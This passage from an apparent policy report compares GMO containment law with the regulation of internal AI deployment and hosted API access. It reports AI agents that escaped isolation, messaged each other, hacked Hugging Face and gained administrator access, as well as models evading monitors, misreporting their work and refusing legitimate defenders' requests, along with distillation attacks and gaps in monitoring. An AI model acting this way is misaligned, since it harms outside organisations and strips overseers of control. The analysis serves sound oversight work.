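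In three of these cases, regulators later approved what had escaped. USDA deregulated the rice and the grass, and the Australian authorities approved the virus. Each decision may have been reasonable by itself, but developers could learn from them that an escape sometimes ends in approval. The payments to rice farmers were probably a stronger deterrent than the $500,000 fine for the grass.

### The price of caution in Europe

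Delays in contained use have been a nuisance more than an obstacle. From 2014 to 2018, eleven countries missed some deadlines, usually for less than 15 per cent of the notifications they assessed, although Slovenia and France each reported a period in which half were late. Delays for crops have been much longer. The deadlines in the release directive add up to little more than a year, not counting pauses. The German company BASF applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato with modified starch for making paper, but did not receive consent until 2010. It stopped selling the potato in Europe in 2012, and in 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the consent because the Commission had not followed the proper procedure.

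Most of the delay comes after the scientific assessment. When the Commission proposes to authorise a crop, national governments vote by qualified majority. Approval requires 55 per cent of the countries, representing 65 per cent of the population, and rejection requires a similar majority. Governments have repeatedly failed to reach either threshold, and the decision has gone back to the Commission. The Commission then usually approves imports of food and feed, but it has been far more reluctant to approve cultivation.

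Maize 1507, which produces its own insecticide, is the clearest example of a stalled application. Its developer applied in 2001, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act on the application. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the crop and five supported it, but the opponents represented too few people to block it. The Commission still did not authorise it. Another vote in 2017 also ended without a qualified majority either way.

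The only modified crop that European farmers have grown on any scale is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Its developer applied for renewal in 2007 and EFSA supported the application in 2009, but officials then left it undecided for years. A consent stays valid while a renewal is pending, so MON 810 remained authorised during the same deadlock that blocked new crops.

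Field trials fell as well, from more than 200 applications in some years of the 1990s to around ten a year by the late 2010s. The rules were only one cause. Supermarkets did not want to sell modified food, and opponents destroyed many trials, which were easier to find because the law makes their locations public. The rules still mattered because a company has little reason to pay for a trial unless it expects to be able to sell the crop. The Czech authorities told the Commission that developers were abandoning gene-edited crop projects because it would be "practically impossible" to put a new GMO on the EU market. The exemption that the EU adopted in 2026 will cover some of those plants.

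### Are the release rules proportionate?

Critics argue that the burden has little to do with demonstrated risk. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found no sign that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had caused environmental problems, though it considered the evolution of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Conventionally bred crops that tolerate herbicides can contribute to that problem too.

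Some regulators make a similar complaint about contained use. Sweden told the Commission that notification for classes 1 and 2 could be abolished "without problems", since workplace and environmental laws could deal with the risks. Britain estimated that about 90 per cent of its notifications were for class 2. It considered the time spent on the lower-risk ones disproportionate and wanted its experts to spend more time on dangerous work. The Netherlands noted that the rules for modified microbes are stricter than those for natural pathogens, which can be much more harmful. These objections are telling because they come from the officials who run the system, who would normally have little to gain from shrinking it.

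Defenders of the permits can answer that successful rules would also produce a clean record, and that some mistakes cannot be undone. The bentgrass case supports the second point. They can also reasonably argue that LL601 did harm, because thousands of farmers lost sales over a plant they had not chosen to grow, and their customers were entitled to refuse it whether or not it was dangerous. Organic farmers can lose sales in the same way if modified pollen reaches their crops. EU countries have "coexistence" rules to keep modified and unmodified crops apart, and these would be needed even for a modified crop that everyone agreed was safe to eat.

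The argument from public consent is harder to judge. Public consultations on laboratories attract very few comments, which suggests that most people are happy to leave contained work to experts. Many Europeans object to modified crops, and a government may reasonably vote as its citizens wish. But the vote is supposed to decide whether to authorise a particular crop after a risk assessment, and a minister who opposes all modified crops will vote the same way whatever the assessors find. The 2015 opt-out gave governments a more honest way to refuse, but it did not end the deadlock over approvals.

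The defenders have a better case for organisms that can spread and persist on their own, and the critics for crops such as maize, which rarely survives without a farmer and has few wild relatives in Europe. EU assessors do examine persistence, but applications for both kinds of plant must go through the same slow procedure and political vote. The 2026 exemption does not distinguish between them either, since an edited perennial grass whose seed blows for miles could qualify on the same terms as edited maize.

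## Should internal use of an AI model be regulated as contained use?

A laboratory that modifies a microbe has legal duties before it has anything to sell, while an AI developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff may have very few. Some researchers want AI law to cover internal use too, and they have a good case, because developers usually use their most capable models internally first. But the comparison works only if internal models are contained, and they aren't always. In July 2026, an internal model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

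### Duties before release

Developers can use a model for a long time before the public sees it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

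*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States regulates dangerous products before anyone sells them. Anyone who wants to possess certain listed agents, such as Ebola virus, must first register with the Department of Health and Human Services. Applicants must submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and the Attorney General assesses whether the applicants are a security risk.

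A manufacturer's duties for a new chemical grow with exposure. If it makes small quantities solely for research, it must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance. Before testing the product with a limited number of customers, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed. The agency requires a permit for tests of new pesticides and considers earlier toxicity tests before granting one.

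These examples show that regulating early use is workable, but not that it is common, because Stix and colleagues chose cases where governments already did this. The chemical rules are probably the best guide for AI, because they cover substances whose effects are still uncertain and limit exposure while the manufacturer finds out more. Officials can put Ebola virus on a list because doctors have seen what it does, but nobody has comparable experience of a newly trained model.

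Kwon and Casper compared the AI rules of the EU, California and New York with a US federal bill and found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether internal use triggers any duties. Second, assessments can become outdated. A model that passes one in January may receive new training and tools every day in February, without any single change looking large enough to report. Third, regulators may lack information. Customers and journalists notice what a public model does, but a regulator may not know that an internal one exists. The regulator may also need information to show that a company falls under the law, but have no power to demand it until it has shown that the law applies.

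Contained-use law partly closes all three, because its duties begin when a laboratory makes the organism and include notification and reassessment. But it still depends on laboratories to notify regulators. This should be less of a problem for AI regulators, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, from an AI system, which combines a model with software, tools and an interface. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers that place a model or a system on the EU market. It also applies to providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

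Pistillo argues that this covers most internal use. A developer that gives its European staff a research agent, a model that uses tools to carry out research tasks, has put a system into service for its own use. The Act also applies to foreign developers if people in the EU use their system's output, so it could cover an agent that ran only in California if colleagues in Paris worked with its results.

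The main objection is that the Act covers a model, unlike a system, only once it is on the market. Pistillo answers with Recital 97 in the preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent needs tools and permissions to do research, so it is almost certainly a system. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on specialised, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

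The same recital contains the best argument against him. It exempts a provider's own model from these obligations if the provider uses it only for in-house work, no product or service for outsiders depends on that work, and the work does not affect people's rights. According to the law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the Act therefore does not generally apply to purely internal use. But another firm, Freshfields, notes that the European Commission's guidelines list some use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

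These readings differ less than they seem to, because much depends on whether the internal work is essential to a product. An agent that writes much of the code for the next public model is probably essential, but a prototype that the developer tests and abandons may not be.

Two other provisions exempt research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. He draws the boundary by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The exemption would then cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not an agent that improves the company's training methods.

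The chemicals rule is partly a containment test, since "controlled conditions" means measures that limit exposure. Pistillo concedes the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a purely scientific finding may be used in the next commercial model.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service or a model reaches the market. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only the period before any use, inside or outside the company, but finds it unclear how much of the training process is exempt. That uncertainty could matter more than the dispute over internal use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype undergoing evaluation, so a lawyer could argue that it was still at the testing stage, an argument a laboratory could not make about a modified microbe.

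Developers can also sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and may proceed only if they judge those risks acceptable. But they must give the regulator a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that if a model stays internal, the regulator mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

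The regulator is the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including questions about safety and security. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would be more intrusive than most laboratory inspections.

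It remains unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company. The amendments of July 2026 left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. After the Hugging Face intrusion, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warned companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

### California and New York

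California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must review their assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended version that takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions. It also adds a register. Large developers must file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the statement every two years. California's law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

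Neither state defines "extensively". A company could let hundreds of researchers use a model for months and say it was still in development. Officials also receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights. But its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

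The table compares the rules in force or due to take effect, using Kwon and Casper's account of the AI laws and Martino Lena's account of the AI Office's powers.

| | EU contained-use directive | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal work? | Yes, from the modification of the microbe | Disputed | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Yes, with the same uncertainty, if there is a link to New York |
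| What the authority receives | Notice of premises and, from class 2, of projects | High-level safety framework | Quarterly risk summaries | Registration and quarterly risk summaries |
| Consent before work starts | Required for classes 3 and 4 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| When the assessment must change | At once if the class or barriers are no longer right | When the developer has reason to think its safety case is materially undermined | Under criteria the developer sets | Under criteria the developer sets |
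| Accident reports | Immediately | Without undue delay for serious incidents, if the model is covered | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside checks | Inspections | Document requests and evaluations | No way to verify summaries | No way to verify summaries |

The largest difference is that Class 3 laboratory work needs written consent, while no AI law in the table makes a developer wait before using a model internally. A 90-day wait for every new version would be hard to defend when developers retrain models continually. A regulator could instead approve a secure computing environment for a given class of model and require developers only to notify it of each new model in that class.

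### Safety levels without a regulator

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily introduced AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. A model that showed more dangerous abilities in tests would need better protection for its weights and stronger safeguards on its use.

Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy kept written risk assessments, now as risk reports, and combined them with safety roadmaps.

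Under GMO law, a university's class 4 laboratory must have an air lock even if a rival is ahead. Anthropic's concern about competitors is understandable, but it is also a reason to put containment levels for AI into law, so that they bind competitors too.

### When internal models get out

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut off many of the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

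An internal team noticed some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service without understanding the wider problem, and the evaluations resumed.

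The agents were soon online again. They were working on a set of 898 security problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test, another internal model used access material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

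OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. That is a legitimate aim, but having fewer safeguards makes the outer barriers more important, just as a microbiologist who works with a dangerous strain needs a more secure laboratory. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

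Contained-use rules would have required an immediate reassessment after the discovery in late May, because the barriers were no longer adequate. The reassessment might have stopped the evaluations about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded more quickly to some early signals. But a legal duty alone would not have been enough, because the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages.

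Outsiders have examined only part of this history. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period does not include the warnings in May and June.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The UK's AI Security Institute saw related behaviour in a simulation when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cybersecurity filters switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates do not show how often a model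 would do the same in everyday work.

### Breakout, misconfiguration and theft

At OpenAI, the agents got past the company's barriers. A misconfiguration, such as Anthropic's, is more like someone leaving the laboratory door open. Combining different kinds of barrier would help against a breakout, as it does with gene drives, but an independent check before the test begins would do more to prevent a misconfiguration.

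Theft of the weights is different because it does not require the model to misbehave. An employee or a foreign intelligence service that copied the file could run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Kwon and Casper list isolated networks, strict access controls, special hardware and monitoring of insiders as defences. They warn that competition gives companies a reason to save money and time on all of them.

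The theft of a model's weights resembles the escape of a microbe more closely than a breakout does. OpenAI's agents did damage elsewhere while OpenAI still controlled the model, so the company could stop them. OpenAI (2026) later reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. No developer could do that to a stolen copy, or to a copy that a model had made of itself. Researchers test separately for the ability to self-copy. A developer therefore needs to protect the weights from theft and also limit what the model can do through a network, since securing the weights does little to stop a model with an open internet connection from doing damage elsewhere.

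GMO law classifies an activity by its barriers, so a microbe is not contained merely because only employees handle it. By the same test, deliberately giving an internal agent free access to the internet would be closer to a release. If an agent broke out of a closed environment, that would be an accident. An AI law should therefore treat internal use as contained only if the developer can show that the barriers exist and work.

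It is uncertain whether European law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Kwon and Casper read the Code's reporting duty as covering a model's whole life, even if the developer never releases it. According to The Next Web, the duty in the Act itself begins only when the model is on the market.

A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a more obvious gap. Introduced on 23 July, it would require developers to report certain grave events, but not those that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, but it happened during structured testing. EU contained-use law has no such exception for a microbe that escapes during an experiment.

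### Effects that barriers do not stop

Some effects of internal use reach the outside world through the work the developer intends. A drug company can grow modified bacteria to make insulin, kill the bacteria and sell the insulin, which medicines regulators examine. An internal research agent may help build a more capable AI model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own estimate that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. Even if the true gain is much smaller, each internal model could speed up development of the next one without escaping.

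A fault can spread in the same way. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with aims its developer did not intend could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successor. An isolated network would not stop the fault from spreading, because the developer itself would release the successor.

Stix and colleagues also worry that a company whose research accelerated in secret could gain an economic or political advantage before any government noticed. In the worst case, somebody could use the technology to stage a coup. That scenario is speculative, but containment could make it more likely, because limiting a model to a few trusted people to protect its weights also gives those people sole use of it.

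Disclosure would address secrecy better than another containment barrier. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected government agencies about a system's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins, and set up a board to oversee that use. Disclosure could reveal trade secrets to rivals, and a company that learned how much computing power a competitor was devoting to internal research might speed up its own. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce both risks, but the regulator would need very good security.

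### A contained-use file for a research agent

Suppose a developer wants an internal agent to write code and run experiments for its next model. AI models have no official risk classes, so the developer borrows the four classes of contained use, which range from negligible to high risk.

The developer first assumes that the agent has attacked an outside network and asks how bad the damage would be. In tests, the agent could break into ordinary business systems, which could disrupt many companies, so the initial class is 3. It then considers exposure. Hundreds of copies would run at once, some for hours without supervision, but in a closed environment and with limited permissions. Since the class 3 barriers seem adequate, the final class is also 3. The file's main entries might be as follows.

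| Entry | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Research on the next model; 200 named employees; no run longer than eight hours without a human check |
| Class | 3, because of the agent's hacking ability and its access to training code |
| Network barriers | No connection to the internet; staff bring in approved software; separate runs cannot exchange data; a second barrier outside the test environment blocks outgoing traffic |
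| Permissions | The agent may read research code and start small experiments. It may not alter its own weights or the monitoring tools, and a person reviews every change to the main training process |
| Protection of the weights | Encrypted storage; two people must approve any copy |
| Emergency plan | The on-call engineer can stop every run without asking the project's managers, then cancels passwords, saves the records and warns any company affected |
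| Reportable accident | Any unauthorised contact with an outside system, any copying of the weights, or any access to administrator passwords, even if no harm follows |
| Trigger for reassessment | New tools or permissions, longer runs, many more copies, a marked rise in test scores, or the failure of any barrier; otherwise every 90 days |
| Effect on research | The share of code and experiments that the agent produces, reported to the regulator each quarter |

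Several entries draw on the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend, such as how long a model runs without human direction and how much of its work an expert reviews. The researchers also suggest repeating certain tests every 90 days, or sooner after a major update.

The file also has to name the people responsible. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories of the EU's Code must assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Here, the head of research might own the risk, a separate security team might monitor the agent, internal auditors might check the barriers, and a board committee might oversee all three. The security team would have to report any sign of a breakout to whoever could stop the work.

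Continual training is harder to deal with. If every small change required a new assessment, staff would soon treat assessments as a formality. The developer could instead set limits for the agent's test scores and permissions, retest it weekly, and reopen the assessment only when it exceeded them. The limits should apply to the total change since the last full assessment, so that many small changes could not add up to a large one unnoticed.

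The definition of a reportable accident involves a similar compromise. Under the definition in the file, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' internet access in late May. If the developer also had to report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file, the regulator might receive thousands of reports and miss the serious one. The developer could instead send quarterly totals of blocked attempts, which would also keep a record of near misses, something Europe's biological accident register lacks.

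Outsiders should also test the barriers. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An inspector who only read the documentation would probably have missed them.

A European laboratory cannot keep its containment measures secret, and neighbours can use that information to question the measures. An AI developer should probably publish the class, the purpose and a summary of the barriers, but give the details only to the regulator, because intruders could use a full description to plan an attack. The model, unlike a bacterium, might also read the description and use it.

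## Is access through an API containment or release?

A developer that offers a model through an API keeps the weights on its own computers, much as a laboratory keeps its microbes indoors. But anyone with an account can give the model instructions, and its answers and actions reach the outside world. Hosted access is closer to release under the EU's definition, because containment measures must limit contact with people and the environment, and a hosted service is meant to provide contact. The developer still has powers that no seed company has over a planted field, so it would be a mistake to treat hosted access the same as planting a crop.

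### What the developer still controls

Researchers call this arrangement structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to Shevlane. The developer offers the model through a controlled interface so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls on a model launched in September 2026. A fast classifier scans conversations for sensitive biology and cybersecurity. A second model checks the response in any flagged conversation against OpenAI's safety rules and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI can make the model refuse more requests from a suspicious account, remove some of the account's functions or ban the user. A business that builds a product on the API can attach an identifier to each of its customers, so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest.

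A separate monitor looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring private data, and can pause or end the task.

The developer can also correct a fault in every copy at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted API, where the developer can update or shut down all instances "with minimal disruption". Doing so becomes more disruptive as access widens. Withdrawing a model that a hospital's software depends on could itself do harm, and a developer with millions of paying customers has a strong reason to look for another remedy.

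OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. It does not cover one of OpenAI's API interfaces. For some requests through another, it cannot link the steps of a task or pause the task automatically.

### What the developer cannot take back

Suppose a user persuades a model to write code that exploits a flaw in a common router. If the developer bans the account an hour later, the user still has the code. If the user had connected the model to a company's network and it had deleted files, the ban would not restore them. A user can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several accounts.

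How much a model's answer matters depends on who receives it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence for biology in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. In one study, novices who used AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices who had only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Using a dangerous answer to make a dangerous organism therefore still takes laboratory skill, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for hazardous sequences. The answer is most useful to somebody who already has skills and a laboratory, and the developer may not know which users have them. The safety of a hosted model therefore depends partly on knowing the customer, unlike that of an air lock, which works the same way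 whoever is outside it.

A defender of the containment view could reply that a model's answers are products, like the insulin made by a drug company's modified bacteria. The comparison fits a translated letter, but it is less convincing for an agent that logs in to a customer's systems, because the model itself is then acting outside containment. It also fails if the answers let someone else rebuild the model's abilities.

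### Distillation as a partial escape

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One of the three developers, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

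A joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), makes similar accusations against six companies. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The American developers also have a commercial interest in the dispute, since they are accusing competitors.

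Distillation trains a student model on another model's outputs, without moving the original model's weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into revealing its protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that OpenAI withholds from users. They did this without breaking encryption or getting into a database. The nearest equivalent in biology is a bacterium that passes a gene to another species. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, any student trained on its outputs would keep working, with whatever safeguards its owner chose. Unlike gene transfer, though, distillation requires somebody to pay for the prompts and the training.

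The escape is partial because the student learns only some of what the teacher can do. It may still learn more than the teacher's answers seem to contain. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work could pick up skills useful in an attack. The company trained two copies of a student, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and one on what an ordinary user sees. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the first usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to help, but not by much.

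Developers say their defences have improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier answer succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. No outsider has confirmed either result. Even a 99 per cent cut in 16 million exchanges would leave 160,000, slightly more than the 150,000 or so that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware notes that distillers also buy records of conversations from legitimate users, which banning fraudulent accounts does not prevent.

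### Three counterparts in GMO law

A breeder can send modified mice to a laboratory without marketing consent if the laboratory keeps them contained. Access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, similarly depends on who the customer is. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. Users of OpenAI's cyber models include NATO's communications agency and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

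The comparison holds for the vetting but not for where the work happens. A laboratory that receives the mice also takes on the duty to contain them. A Daybreak customer never holds the weights, but may use the model on real software and networks. Some customers, including IBM and Cisco, can also build the models into services for their own clients, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI learns little about IBM's clients by vetting IBM.

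**A monitored field trial** resembles API access in that the operator watches what happens and can stop it. But a trial plot has an address, a size and usually an end date, and the company's own staff run the trial under a plan that an authority has approved. A public chatbot has no such limits, and its users decide what it does.

**A marketed product with renewable consent** is the best match for ordinary public access, because anybody can buy the product and the company has to keep monitoring it. However, a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a crop, since it stops when the developer switches it off, while plants can keep growing after consent ends. The comparison also depends on the product staying the same, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight. This is useful for repairing a fault, but it means that customers may be using a version that nobody has assessed.

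### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text-generating model. It published a small version in February, withholding the full one as too dangerous, then released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Each stage made a version's weights public, so OpenAI could have cancelled later stages but could not have withdrawn a version it had already released.

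*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Tighter control may reduce misuse but concentrates power in the developer. The scale is useful because it gives more options than open or closed. But two services at the API level can differ greatly in risk if one answers questions for the public and the other lets vetted experts attack software.

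Staging works better on a hosted service than it did for GPT-2, because the developer can go back a step. Staging a hosted service therefore fits the step-by-step principle of GMO law better.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours.

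The launch began on 3 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the critical rating. The table shows the stages, based on OpenAI's accounts and, for the order of access, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Stage | Evidence before it began | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use inside OpenAI | Tests of whether the model respects limits, then a period of restricted use | OpenAI |
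| Selected Daybreak organisations, from 3 September | Tests of hacking and biological abilities, safeguards and behaviour, some by outsiders | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers, "in the coming days" | The same tests | The same people |
| Advanced cyber functions, first for a few testers and later through Daybreak Blue | Tests of which security tasks the model completes or refuses | OpenAI |

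The internal stage fits the step-by-step principle well, because a failed test would have blocked wider use. Outsiders contributed to the second stage. The security firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI relied on its own more worrying results and kept the higher classification. That resembles the contained-use rule that a laboratory in doubt must apply the stricter measures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused. Four firms tried to break the safeguards, but none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

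None of these testers could stop the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute could not finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A seed company with an unfinished crop assessment would have had to wait for consent.

The third stage is the hardest to defend as a separate step. OpenAI announced it on the day the second stage began, and a few days with selected organisations cannot have shown much about use by the public. The interval delayed access more than it tested the model. Customers were impatient even with that delay. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon.

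OpenAI was more careful with the advanced cyber functions. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required it to demonstrate an attack on a known flaw, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which was trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include the rest over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These limits on customers and networks are the closest that hosted access has come to a fenced plot.

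OpenAI's conduct suggests that a bad result might have stopped the next stage. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Later in September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions or report accurately on its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. But OpenAI also chose which results counted as bad. It launched Astra even though tests showed that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors when told to, because other tests showed it breaking restrictions less often. That may have been a sound decision. A GMO applicant makes similar judgments about its own evidence, but someone else then decides whether they are good enough.

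Caution also hindered people trying to protect their systems. Axios reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates from several companies' models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

### A category of its own

Hosted access needs its own legal category. If the law treated it as containment, developers could expose millions of people to a model without anyone outside the company checking the effects. Developers would have less reason to keep the weights private if the law treated hosted access as full release, because they would get no credit for doing so. The category could have grades, based on how well the developer knows the users, what the model may do for them and how quickly the developer can withdraw the model.

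| Grade | Users | Permissions | Ability to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone with an account | Answers and low-risk tasks | The developer can suspend any account and restore an earlier version of the model |
| Identified | People and businesses whose identity the developer has checked | Agents that act in the user's own systems | The developer can also stop a task while it is running |
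| Vetted | Organisations approved for a stated purpose | Advanced cyber or biological work, from named networks | The developer can also trace each task to a person, and any client of the organisation needs separate approval |

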